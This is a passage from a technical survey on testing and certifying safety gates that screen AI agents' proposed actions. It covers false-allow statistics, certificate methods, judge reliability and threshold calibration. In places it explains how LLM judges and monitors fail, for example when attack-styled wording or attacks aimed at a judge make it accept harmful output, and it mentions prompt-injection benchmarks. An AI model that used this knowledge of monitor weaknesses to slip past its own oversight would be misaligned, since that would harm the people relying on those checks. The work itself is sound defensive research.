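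Enriching the sample with unsafe cases can shorten the test. A false-allow rate of 0.1% at 5% autonomy is 0.005% of all proposals. If 30% of proposals are unsafe under some perturbation in the budget, the miss rate on those proposals has to be below about 0.017%. Showing this takes around 18,000 unsafe cases without a miss, instead of 59,900 proposals of all kinds. The tester still needs a natural sample to estimate the autonomy share and the share of unsafe proposals, but that sample can be much smaller.

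### Reused, clustered and shared cases

These formulas assume that the tester runs one gate once on independent cases. A developer may instead adjust the gate after finding a false allow and test it again. A gate with a true rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of showing no false allows in a test of 1,000 allowed actions. If ten versions each have that chance independently, at least one will show none about 40% of the time. Reusing the same cases can make the problem worse, because the developer can fix those particular failures without improving the gate elsewhere.

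Holding out some cases until the end avoids this. Delattre and colleagues used half of the data to choose a scaling setting for their learned gates, then reported the false-allow rate on the other half. Using the selection half, they ruled out one setting that had produced a false-allow rate of 10%.

A tester who checks the interval after every batch, and stops when it looks good enough, also has more than a 5% chance of passing a bad gate. To monitor a gate in operation, Delattre and colleagues used an upper limit that stays valid however often someone checks it, because it divides the 5% among the successive checks. On a stream of card transactions, it put the false-allow rate at no more than 2.1% after 500 to 1,000 audited actions. They also give a baseline of 28–34% for audits of that stream and don't explain the difference. The limit reacts slowly because it uses the gate's whole history.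 When they raised the false-allow rate from 2% to 12% in a simulation, the stopping rule based on the limit took another 9,881 audits to stop the gate. Comparing recent decisions with earlier ones gave a faster reaction to large changes.

Cases are clustered when they share a customer, a template or a fault. If each cluster has *m* cases with a correlation of *ρ* between them, *n* cases carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Suppose a test has 3,000 allowed actions from 30 templates, with 100 actions per template and a correlation of 0.1. These carry about as much information as 275 independent actions, so if none is unsafe, the upper limit on the rate is 1.1% rather than 0.1%. Perturbations of the same record also form a cluster, so 1,000 variations of each of three refunds should not count as 3,000 independent cases.

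The earlier tests by Lyu and colleagues are an extreme example, because they repeated 15 distinct cases tens of thousands of times. The repetitions show that the software behaves consistently, but only the 15 cases count as a sample of what an agent might encounter. With no failures among them, the upper limit on the failure rate is at least 18%.

For clustered data, a tester can calculate an interval by repeatedly resampling whole clusters, as Ray did with suites of related tasks. That doesn't work when the tests found no failures, because resampling can't produce one. The tester then has to use the number of clusters or the formula above.

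When several gates are tested on the same cases, the comparison should be paired, because a case that is hard for one gate is likely to be hard for the others. Only the cases on which two gates differ help show which is better. Ray reran 389 agent tasks with and without a gate. With one gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and five succeeded only when it was present, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance. With another gate, the counts were 29 and 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

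Comparing more gates raises the chance of finding a spurious difference. In 22 independent comparisons of equally good gates, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 68%. Ray had 23 language-model judges score the same 132 items and compared 22 of them with a reference judge. After correcting for the number of comparisons, he couldn't show that any was better than the reference. Nor could he show that any was equally good, because 132 items were too few to detect moderate differences. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, name small datasets as one reason it can be impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly.

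### Labels from policy engines, people and language models

A policy engine gives the most reliable labels because it evaluates the written rule itself. It should be separate from the gate's code, or one bug could make both wrong in the same way. Delattre and colleagues compared their exact neighborhood gate with an independent engine on 200,000 generated records, 1,000 for each of 200 policies, and found no disagreement. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is 0.0015% if the records are independent, but 1.5% if a bug would affect every record under a policy. Neither limit covers mistakes in the written rule, because the engine would reproduce them.

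People have to label cases when no one can write the policy as a rule. Their errors matter most when the false-allow rate is low. At a true rate of 0.1%, ten of 10,000 allowed actions are unsafe. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of the safe actions as unsafe, they add about 100 false reports, and the measured rate rises to around 1.1%.

Unsafe actions that the labeller misses have the opposite effect. If a labeller recognizes a share *s* of unsafe actions, a count of zero supports an upper limit of about 3/(*ns*) instead of 3/*n*. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 596 chatbot responses. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful responses, but three general language models found between 6% and 65%. If a labeller recognized only 6% to 65% of unsafe actions, 2,995 allowed actions with no reported false allows would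 give an upper limit of between 0.15% and 1.7%, not 0.1%.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested judges under harder conditions in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They used five methods to get harmful responses from four open-weight chat models, for 100 requests from a standard test set. An automated judge flagged responses as harmful, and people then reviewed 6,642 of these and labelled only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. A check of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

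The researchers then ran four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. They give the average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Guessing would score 50%. Changing the threshold didn't help. For responses from one of the chat models, a judge called JailJudge had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't help much either, because they often made the same mistakes, and on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

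These results show that high accuracy on ordinary responses can disappear when an attack changes the style of the text. They don't mean that language-model judges are right only half the time in general, because the set contained only responses that had already convinced one judge. It left out the many plain refusals that any judge would label correctly. The judges were also fairly small models that assessed chat responses, not tool calls. A strong model that checks whether a refund exceeds a stated limit has an easier task.

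*Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that minor changes to a response raised one judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points, even though the response remained just as harmful. The paper also reports that attacks aimed at a judge could make it accept every response.

A tester who uses a language model for labels should therefore have people check a sample of them, including actions the model labelled safe. Suppose a gate allows 3,000 actions and the model labels 30 of them unsafe. People review those 30 and confirm eight, which gives a false-allow rate of 0.27%. They also review a random 300 of the other 2,970 and find none unsafe. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 2,970, or about 30 more actions, could still be unsafe, so the false-allow rate could be as high as about 1.3%. To lower that limit, people would have to review more of the actions the model labelled safe.

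## Certifying that an action is safe throughout the budget

A certificate avoids the main weakness of a search, which can miss an unsafe record within the perturbation budget. Wrong labels and numerical drift can combine to make a gate allow an unsafe action, so the proof has to cover both together.

### Testing every permitted set of labels

Delattre and colleagues certify an action in three steps:

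1. List every set of labels that the budget permits, including the observed one. Each set is a branch.
2. In each branch, test whether the action is safe for every permitted drift in the numbers. The permitted numbers form a ball of radius *ε* around the observed ones.
3. Allow the action only if every branch passes.

The credit-check record has two branches, one for each possible source. The "credit check" branch passes, but the "sanctions screen" branch fails because the score could reach 0.56, above the limit of 0.52. The gate therefore sends the case to a reviewer.

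This covers the whole budget because every permitted record has one of the listed sets of labels and therefore lies in one of the balls. That half of the proof is deterministic because the gate doesn't sample the labels.

The method is practical only if the list of branches is short. In the tests that used a policy engine, there were 8 branches with one wrong label permitted, 24 with two, and 36 with three. In a larger synthetic test, there were 18, 109, and 256. Delattre and colleagues report that the computation required rose about fivefold with two wrong labels and tenfold with three.

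Step 2 is harder because a ball contains infinitely many records. The right test depends on whether the policy is a written rule or a trained classifier and, for a classifier, on how much the developer knows about it.

### An exact test for written rules

When there is a single limit, as with the refunds, the gate adds the largest permitted drift to the observed number and checks that the sum is within the limit.

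Many rules combine several fields. Suppose a rule adds up the numbers in a record, *x*, using weights *w*, and permits the action if the weighted sum *w*·*x* is at most *b*. The branch passes if

*w*·*x* + *ε*‖*w*‖ ≤ *b*,

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A drift of length *ε* raises the weighted sum most when it points in the same direction as *w*, and it then adds exactly *ε*‖*w*‖. The test therefore passes when the whole ball is safe and fails when any part of it is unsafe.

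Suppose a rule requires the risk score plus half the scaled payment amount to be at most 0.80. For a score of 0.46 and an amount of 0.40, the sum is 0.66. The weights are 1 and 0.5, so ‖*w*‖ is about 1.12, and a drift of 0.10 can add up to 0.112. The worst case is 0.772, so the branch passes. If another label lowered the limit to 0.72, the branch for that label would fail.

The formula depends on the shape of the budget. If each field *i* has its own limit *rᵢ*, every field can drift by its full amount at once, so the added term is the sum of *rᵢ*|*wᵢ*|. With a limit of 0.10 for both fields in the example, the added term is 0.15, which raises the worst case to 0.81. The branch then fails even under the lenient limit.

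If a policy has several conditions that must all hold, the gate tests each one separately. This is still exact, because all the conditions hold throughout the ball only if each one does. Separate tests don't work for numerical conditions joined by "or", because each record in the ball might satisfy one condition or the other even if neither condition holds throughout. Rules that multiply two fields, such as price times quantity, also need a different test.

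Delattre and colleagues' software reads each rule's source code and reports any rule that doesn't have the right form. In a test, it rejected all 20 such rules. For rules it accepts, the certificate applies to the policy itself. The certificate can still fail if the real deviation is an escape or if someone wrote the rule incorrectly.

### The Lipschitz margin test

When no one can write the policy down, the developer has to certify a trained classifier. Suppose the classifier gives each record a score *h*, with positive scores meaning "safe". Its Lipschitz constant *L* is the most that the score can change per unit of distance. A drift of at most *ε* can then lower the score by at most *Lε*, so the branch passes if

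*h* > *Lε*.

With *L* equal to 1 and *ε* equal to 0.10, a score of 0.13 passes because it can't fall below 0.03. A score of 0.07 fails, although the classifier might still output "safe" throughout the ball. The gate runs the classifier only once per branch, and the result is deterministic.

The test requires an upper limit on *L*. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) calculated one for large image classifiers by combining limits for each layer. Their classifiers gave each class a separate score, and two scores can move towards each other, so the top score had to lead by √2·*Lε*. For a network trained in the usual way, the calculated limit was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, so a certificate based on it would cover a distance about 40 times too small. They therefore changed the training to reward large margins relative to *L*.

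Later work built the limit into the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this research, describes layers that can never increase the distance between two inputs. A network made only of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the developer no longer has to estimate it. The learned gate that Delattre and colleagues certify this way has such layers.

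The certificates can be small even when *L* is known to be at most 1. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate underestimates the distance to the classifier's decision boundary wherever the score rises more slowly than that distance. For example, if a record is 0.20 from the boundary but the score rises only 0.4 per unit of distance, the score is 0.08, and the gate refuses an action it could have certified.

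### Randomized smoothing

Some classifiers have no known Lipschitz constant, or the developer may only be able to send them records and read the answers. Randomized smoothing works in these cases because it replaces the classifier with a vote over many noisy copies of the record. For each branch, the gate does the following:

1. Add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ* to the numbers, and repeat this many times.
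2. Count how many of the noisy copies the classifier calls safe.
3. From that count, calculate *p*, a lower confidence limit on the true share of noisy copies that the classifier would call safe.
4. Pass the branch if Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *ε*/*σ*) ≥ *τ*.

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The threshold *τ* is the share of safe votes that must remain after the worst permitted drift.

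*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the result behind this formula, after two earlier papers had given weaker versions. Of all the classifiers that produce the same share *p*, the one that loses safe votes fastest as the record drifts has a flat boundary at right angles to the drift. If the record is a distance *D* from such a boundary, the share of safe votes is Φ(*D*/*σ*), so a share of *p* means that *D* is *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). A drift of *ε* towards the boundary reduces the distance to *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *ε*, and the share falls to the value in step 4, which is the lowest that any classifier with the same *p* can reach after that drift.

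Their own test required only a majority of safe votes, a *τ* of 0.5. They certified correct answers for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against any change of length less than 0.5. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image, and each certificate took 110 seconds. A classifier for records with a few numbers runs much faster.

The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, so a gate that certifies the vote but then acts on a single answer from the classifier would lose the guarantee.

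### How many noisy copies the test needs

Delattre and colleagues set both *ε* and *σ* to 0.10 and *τ* to 0.90. Since *ε*/*σ* is 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.2816, Φ⁻¹(*p*) must be at least 2.2816, so *p* must be at least 0.98874 in every branch.

The confidence limits can also be wrong by chance. Suppose the gate has ten branches and the developer accepts a 0.001 chance that at least one limit is too high. Dividing this equally allows 0.0001 for each branch. If the classifier classifies all *n* noisy copies as safe, the lower limit is 0.0001^(1/*n*). With 800 copies, that is 0.98855, below the 0.98874 needed. The gate would therefore reject every action, even when all 800 copies in every branch are classified as safe. It needs at least 814 copies per branch to allow any action.

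With eight branches, each gets an error allowance of 0.000125. The lower limit for 800 safe copies rises to 0.98883, which is just enough. That would explain why, in one test with 800 copies, smoothing allowed about 1.6% of the robust-safe cases rather than none. Those cases must have had no unsafe copy in any branch.

Adding copies helps because the gate can then accept a larger share of unsafe ones. With ten branches and 2,000 copies per branch, it can accept up to six unsafe copies in each branch, or 0.3%. With 10,000 copies per branch, it can accept about 75, or 0.75%. In one comparison, going from 2,000 to 10,000 copies raised the share of robust-safe cases allowed from 13–19% to 23–32%.

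A stricter threshold needs even more copies. When Delattre and colleagues raised *τ* to 0.95, smoothing with 2,000 copies allowed no actions in any of three domains. By the same calculation, smoothing with eight branches would have needed about 2,200 copies to allow an action, even if every copy was safe.

The test requires a case to be farther from an unsafe record than the budget, however many copies it uses. If the classifier has a flat boundary and matches the policy, the gate allows only cases at least *ε* + *σ*Φ⁻¹(*τ*) from an unsafe record. With the settings above, that distance is 0.228, more than twice the budget. In the policy-engine tests, the robust-safe cases that the gate allowed averaged 0.378 from an unsafe record, and those it refused averaged 0.189.

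### Errors that add up over many decisions

An error allowance of 0.001 applies to each decision, so over 10,000 decisions it permits about ten failed certificates. If every decision used its full allowance and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be more than 99.99%. A certificate fails when the confidence limit in one of its branches is too high. The action may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

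A developer can instead fix the total allowance and divide it among the expected number of decisions. A total of 0.01 over 10,000 decisions leaves 0.000001 for each decision and a tenth of that for each of ten branches. The minimum number of noisy copies then rises from 814 to 1,424, and a gate that keeps the same number of copies allows fewer actions. Delattre and colleagues measured the effect on robust-safe cases in finance:

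| Decisions covered | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 0.001 for every decision | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Smoothing, total of 0.01 divided equally | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Lipschitz margin test | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The approach in the first row keeps its coverage but gives no useful guarantee about the whole period. Using most of the allowance on early decisions raised coverage to 21% at the start, but coverage later fell almost to zero. Using more copies where needed restored coverage to 22–29%, but required 4 to 16 times as much sampling.

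The Lipschitz test uses no random samples, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as the gate makes more decisions. The test is the better choice for a gate that will make thousands of decisions, if the developer can train a suitable network. Smoothing is more useful for a limited batch of decisions, or when the developer can't change the classifier.

### Complete verification

The Lipschitz and smoothing tests can reject an action even when the classifier labels every record within the budget as safe. Complete verification avoids this by solving for the worst record exactly.

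The check relies on the structure of a common type of neural network. Each unit in the network adds up its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive (on), or zero if it isn't (off). Fixing which units are on and which are off turns the whole network into a linear formula. Mixed-integer programming optimizes linear formulas that contain yes-or-no choices. Its solver searches for a record in the ball, and a matching set of on and off units, for which the classifier's score is zero or less. The branch fails if the solver finds one and passes if it proves that none exists.

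A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one, but Brau and colleagues explain that complete verification of these networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

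Teams now test their verification tools on shared problems in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a round with eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. Delattre and colleagues couldn't run one of the established verifiers and wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program instead, so a developer who wants to verify a gate could start with the competition's tools.

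Their version is slightly cautious. The solver can handle only flat surfaces, so they enclosed each ball in a flat-sided shape. This shape contains a few records outside the budget, and the gate may refuse an action because of one of them.

### Coverage and cost

Delattre and colleagues compared the tests on cases labelled by a policy engine, with a budget of one wrong label and a drift of 0.10. The table gives results for finance, server monitoring and security operations, in that order. The false-allow rates are worst-case.

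| Branch test | Robust-safe cases allowed | False allows | Time per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 100% in all three | 0% | Under 0.001 ms |
| Lipschitz margin | 32%, 35%, 37% | 0% | 7–17 ms |
| Smoothing, 10,000 copies | 32%, 33%, 34% | 0% | 61–132 ms |
| Complete verification | 100% in all three | 0%, 0%, 0.85% | About 1,700 ms |

If the policy is a written rule of the right form, the exact test is the best choice because it is the fastest, allows every robust-safe case and certifies the policy itself. It takes under a microsecond for a compiled rule with one limit. A slower implementation, tested on rules with up to 12 conditions, took about 39 microseconds, which is still negligible.

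The Lipschitz test refused about two-thirds of the robust-safe cases. According to the paper, complete verification of the same classifier showed that it classified all of these cases as safe throughout the budget. Their scores were positive but too small to pass the Lipschitz test, because they rose more slowly than the distance from the boundary. Delattre and colleagues therefore attribute the lost coverage to training rather than to the bound on *L*, which was nearly exact.

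The developer can recover some of the lost coverage by multiplying the classifier's numeric inputs by a constant, so that the score can rise faster. This also multiplies *L*, and the test has to use the larger value. In finance, a factor of three raised coverage to 59%, and a factor of six gave 78% in another test. But with policy-engine labels, factors of four or more led to false allows when two labels could be wrong. In a separate benchmark, the Lipschitz test reached about 65% coverage without false allows. So the range of 32–37% describes one set of trained gates and isn't a limit of the method.

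The learned tests also allow more when the budget is smaller. At a drift of 0.03, the Lipschitz test allowed 41–54% of robust-safe cases.

Whether 1.7 seconds is too slow depends on the action. The language model in these experiments took about 2.5 seconds to write each step, so complete verification would make each step about two-thirds longer, while the Lipschitz test would add less than 1%. Delattre and colleagues treat complete verification as a tool for checking a gate offline, but it could also suit rare, expensive actions. A purchasing agent can wait two seconds before placing a €5,000 order, and a person would take much longer to review it.

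### Why certifying a gate does not certify the policy

The exact test proves that the policy permits the action throughout the budget. The other three prove only that a classifier's prediction stays "safe". Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model misclassifies a record with high confidence, the certificate guarantees that it gives nearby records the same wrong label.

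Suppose a learned gate sets the sanctions limit at 0.54, but the policy sets it at 0.52. For an observed score of 0.43, the worst case is 0.53. The gate certifies the action because 0.53 is below its own limit, and the proof is correct. But if the score came from the sanctions screen and had drifted to 0.53, the action would be unsafe. The gate wrongly certifies every observed score above 0.42 and up to 0.44. If it had set the limit at 0.50, it would make no false allows here, but it would refuse some safe actions.

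So a certified learned gate is safe only if it never overestimates how far a case is from being unsafe. This is the part of gate–policy fidelity that affects false allows, and no certificate can prove it from the classifier alone. In the table of coverage and cost, the 0.85% of false allows under complete verification came from this kind of mismatch. The Lipschitz test had none in the same domain, probably because it is more conservative and excluded the cases near the limit where the classifier was wrong. A more precise proof can therefore allow more of the unsafe actions that the classifier mistakes for safe ones.

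In their main results, Delattre and colleagues report no false allows in any setting. Other results in the same paper are less favourable:

| Cases | Branch test | Right on observed records | Robust-safe cases allowed | False allows among certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card transactions | Smoothing | 99.9% | 20–24% | 0% |
| Server readings | Lipschitz | 83% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy-engine benchmark | Lipschitz | About 91% | About 65% | 0% |
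| Synthetic records, up to 50 numbers | Smoothing | 97–99.7% | 38–60% | 0% |
| Synthetic records, 100 numbers | Smoothing | 92% | Not given | 23% |
| Card transactions | Lipschitz | Not given | Not given | 8.2% |

In the main results, smoothed gates allowed 6.5–7.3% of robust-safe cases under policy-engine rules and 20–34% under rules based on payment law, again with no false allows.

Accuracy on observed records doesn't predict which gates have false allows. The gate for server readings was right on only 83% of records but had no false allows, while the gate for 100-number records was right on 92% and had a false-allow rate of 23%. The first gate's mistakes were presumably either refusals of safe actions or on records too close to the limit for the gate to certify. To find false allows, a tester has to check the actions a gate certified against the policy throughout the budget.

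The 8.2% is the most important exception because it comes from the same kind of card data as one of the zeros. The zero for card transactions in the main results is for smoothing, and the table there has no row for the Lipschitz test on this data. The paper's text also states that every neighborhood gate refused all the witnesses in the comparison, but its table shows that the Lipschitz gate allowed 1.5% of them.

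Delattre and colleagues attribute the 8.2% to a mismatch between the classifier and the policy, and say that the certificate for the classifier remains valid. If the proof and the software are correct, this explanation must be right, because a certified action can be unsafe only if the classifier accepts some record in the budget that the policy rejects. But the explanation doesn't show why the mismatch was so large in that run, or how a developer could have predicted it. Their evidence comes from complete verification of gates trained on policy-engine labels, rather than from examining the gate that produced the 8.2%.

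Other experiments in the paper suggest possible causes. The scaling setting that the researchers ruled out for its 10% false-allow rate was too small for the classifier to represent the limit accurately. Irrelevant fields also reduced accuracy. When the policy used only five of 100 numbers, a classifier given all 100 agreed with the policy 74% of the time, compared with 98% for one given only those five. A developer who knows which fields the policy depends on can reduce this error by giving the gate only those fields.

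The evidence behind the reported false-allow rates of zero also varies in strength. One is based on 24 certified actions, and a gate with a true false-allow rate of 8.2% would have a 13% chance of producing no false allows in a sample that small. The evidence from the policy-engine benchmark is stronger, because the 95% upper limit on its false-allow rate is 2.2%.

Checking certified actions in this way requires an oracle that can label every record in the budget. Real fraud labels don't provide one, because nobody knows whether a transaction would still have been fraudulent with a slightly different amount. A learned gate is also most useful in such cases, because no written rule exists. A developer can count the frauds among certified transactions, but can't show that the gate is faithful to the policy throughout the budget.

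All of these figures come from the developers. Delattre and colleagues ran the experiments on one workstation and promise to release the code. Repeating the card experiment with several separately trained Lipschitz gates would show whether 8.2% is typical.

### Other certified and verified gates

Other researchers use "certified" and "verified" for different guarantees. VeriGuard, which Delattre and colleagues compare with their own system, writes a policy as code, formally verifies it, then checks each action against it. The proof covers the code, not the accuracy of the record. Judging by the published description of how it evaluates actions, VeriGuard is a point gate, so it would allow every witness. ToolCert, which they also discuss, certifies a lower limit on how often an agent picks the right tool when an attacker has written misleading tool descriptions. It doesn't cover what the agent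 does with the tool's result.

Ray calls a gate sound if the actions it lets through never violate the policy, and transparent if it never blocks or alters an action that complies. Under these definitions, which take the record as given, a neighborhood gate can't be transparent because it blocks every witness, including the many whose records are correct. It has to block them all to guarantee safety because it can't distinguish correct records from wrong ones.

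*AI Harness* (2026) lists the information a gate must keep before anyone can certify it, including the facts available at the time of the decision, the disturbances that may occur between the decision and its effect, and the order of events. In the credit-check example, suppose the software that builds the record replaced both source labels with "screening". The gate could no longer determine which limit applied. It could still be safe by always using the stricter limit, but it would then refuse actions it could have allowed with a more detailed record.

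In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), a certificate is a bundle of documents attached to an action. It includes a standard description of the action, records of the checks and approvals, and the data needed to replay the decision. An auditor could use it to find out who approved a refund and what information the approval was based on. The certificate doesn't prove that the refund would still be safe if that information were slightly wrong.

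None of the four branch tests suits a language model that judges whole transcripts. The model has no simple formula to check and is far too large for complete verification. Its attention layers, which relate each word to the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, researchers have built modified versions with one, but no network of this type has been certified over distances comparable to those for image classifiers. Delattre and colleagues consider smoothing infeasible too, because text has no natural equivalent of a small numerical drift, and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

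## Setting a judge's threshold and carrying the rate over to whole runs

No certificate covers a language model that judges emails or shell commands, but its developer can limit how many unsafe actions it misses by choosing the score at which the gate blocks. The resulting statistical guarantee applies to the average over many actions like the ones used to set the threshold. It covers rewordings only if the developer adds a separate allowance for them.

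### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Ray asked judges to rate each proposed action from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly in breach of a policy). The gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false blocks.

As a made-up example, suppose a judge scores 100 unsafe and 100 safe emails:

| Score | Unsafe emails | Safe emails | Unsafe emails per safe one |
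|---|---|---|---|
| 81–100 | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| 51–80 | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 21–50 | 8 | 25 | 0.32 |
| 0–20 | 2 | 60 | 0.03 |

A threshold of 51 misses 10% of the unsafe emails and blocks 15% of the safe ones. A threshold of 21 misses 2% and blocks 40%. If the developer can accept a miss rate of 5%, the gate can block every email that scores 51 or higher and a random 62.5% of those that score 21–50. It then misses 5% of the unsafe emails and blocks 30.6% of the safe ones.

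No other rule using these four score bands can miss 5% of unsafe emails and block fewer safe ones. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* states for tests in general. The best rule ranks cases by how many times more common they are among unsafe actions than among safe ones, blocks from the top down, and decides at random at the borderline value. The lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate forms a curve, the Neyman–Pearson frontier. Changing the threshold only moves the gate along this curve. The developer needs scores that better separate safe from unsafe actions to get below it.

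More context can provide that separation, if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls in which only the source of the instruction differed. In one version the user had asked for the action, and in the other the request came from a tool's output. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. Given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorized version higher in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108.

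### Why AUC does not fix the operating point

Developers often summarize a judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random unsafe action higher than a random safe one. Two judges with the same AUC can block very different shares of safe actions at the same miss rate. Suppose judge A scores 80% of unsafe actions above every safe action, but its scores for the other 20% are distributed like those of safe actions. Judge B scores 80% of safe actions below every unsafe action, but its scores for the other 20% are distributed like those of unsafe actions. Both have an AUC of 0.90. To reach a miss rate of 5%, judge A has to block three-quarters of the unsafe actions it scores like safe ones, so it also blocks 75% of all safe actions. Judge B has to block 95% of the safe actions it scores like unsafe ones, which is only 19% of all safe actions.

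A developer should therefore state the target as a pair of rates, such as at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks, and check whether the judge's curve reaches it. The curve also depends on the kind of violation. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's harmful-content classifier. On 60 tool calls, it missed 15% of the violations and blocked 9% of the safe calls. On attackers' instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted text meant to divert an agent from its task, it missed 46% at almost the same false-block rate.

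### From one step to a whole run

A miss rate describes one unsafe action, but an agent may take dozens of steps in a run. Let *β* be the miss rate and *H* the number of steps. If every step is a violation and the misses are independent, the gate catches all of them with probability (1 − *β*)^*H*, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*.

If only a share *q* of the steps are violations, each step leads to a miss with probability *qβ*, and the chance is

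1 − (1 − *qβ*)^*H*.

For a miss rate of 1%, the results are:

| Steps in the run | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is a violation | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 2% of steps are violations | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

The same gate can therefore let an unsafe action through in 1% of 50-step runs or in 40% of them, depending on how often the agent proposes violations. To keep the chance of letting one through below 5% over 50 steps, the miss rate must be below 5.1% if 2% of steps are violations, and below 0.10% if all of them are. Anyone who estimates *q*, the share of steps that are violations, from ordinary traffic is assuming that no attacker will raise it.

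Independence is also a strong assumption, because a judge that misses one disguised payment will probably miss the next one like it. If all 50 steps are violations, the chance of at least one miss can range from 1%, when the misses all fall in the same runs, to 50%, when no run contains more than one. The upper figure is the union bound, *Hβ*, which holds however the misses are related.

False blocks also add up over a run. If a gate has an independent 5% chance of blocking each safe action, 92% of runs with 50 safe actions will include at least one false block.

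### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the threshold from examples without assuming anything about the shape of the judge's scores. Ray's version works as follows:

1. Collect *n* actions known to be unsafe, of the kind the gate will encounter.
2. Have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose *δ*, the highest acceptable chance of an unsafe run, and *H*, the largest number of steps in a run.
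4. Calculate *k* = ⌊(*n* + 1)*δ*/*H*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
5. Use the *k*-th smallest score as the threshold, and block every action that reaches it. If *k* is zero, block everything.

Suppose there are 99 known violations, *δ* is 5% and *H* is 1. Then *k* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-smallest score. A new violation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it scores below the threshold, which would put it in one of the lowest five places, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. For longer runs, the method limits the chance of a miss at each step to *δ*/*H*, so by the union bound the chance of any miss during the run is at most *δ*.

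With only 17 violations, (*n* + 1)*δ* is 18 × 0.05, or 0.9, which rounds down to zero, so the gate has to block everything. Even a threshold low enough to catch all 17 would miss the 5% target, because the next violation has a 1 in 18 chance (5.6%) of scoring lower than all of them. The developer needs at least 19 violations. For runs of 20 steps, each step may have a miss rate of only 0.25%, so *n* + 1 has to be at least 400 and the developer needs at least 399 violations.

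Ray's comparison of 23 judges showed this effect on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 from ordinary users and 35 from attackers. He repeatedly split the instructions in half, setting each threshold on one half and testing it on the other, which left 17 or 18 violations for calibration. At a target of 5%, all 23 gates blocked everything.

At a target of 10%, the gate that used Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, missed 1% of the violations and blocked 78% of the safe instructions. If 20% of an agent's proposals were unsafe, that gate would have an autonomy share of about 18% and a false-allow rate of 1.1%. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of the violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, too high to confirm that the gate met the target. Testing 23 judges at four targets gave 92 results. In 24 of them, the gate met the target only by blocking everything, and in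 26 the upper limit was within the target. In the other 42, the measured miss rate was within the target but the upper limit was above it.

### What the judge's quality changes

The guarantee holds even if the judge is poor. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) makes this point about a related gate, which decides when a simple model can replace a complex one. If the gate's scores are overconfident, calibration compensates with a more extreme threshold. How well the scores rank cases mainly affects how many the gate lets through.

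Ray's results on the 60 tool calls fit this. At a target miss rate of 10%, a judge with an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, blocked every safe call. A judge with an AUC of 0.92 blocked 58% of them, and one with an AUC of 0.98 blocked 3%. All three had average miss rates below 10%.

### An average over possible calibration sets

The 5% limit holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 19 violations, the threshold is the lowest of 19 scores, so one unusually low score can shift it a long way. If scores vary continuously, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the threshold's true miss rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%.

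A developer who wants 95% confidence in the one threshold that will be used needs more examples. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), which studies classifiers that may decline to answer, gives the minimum number of examples as the smallest *n* for which (1 − *α*)^*n* is no more than *η*. Here *α* is the permitted error rate and *η* is the permitted chance that the true error rate exceeds *α*. With both at 5%, *n* must be at least 59 instead of 19. For the 20-step run, it must be about 1,200 instead of 399.

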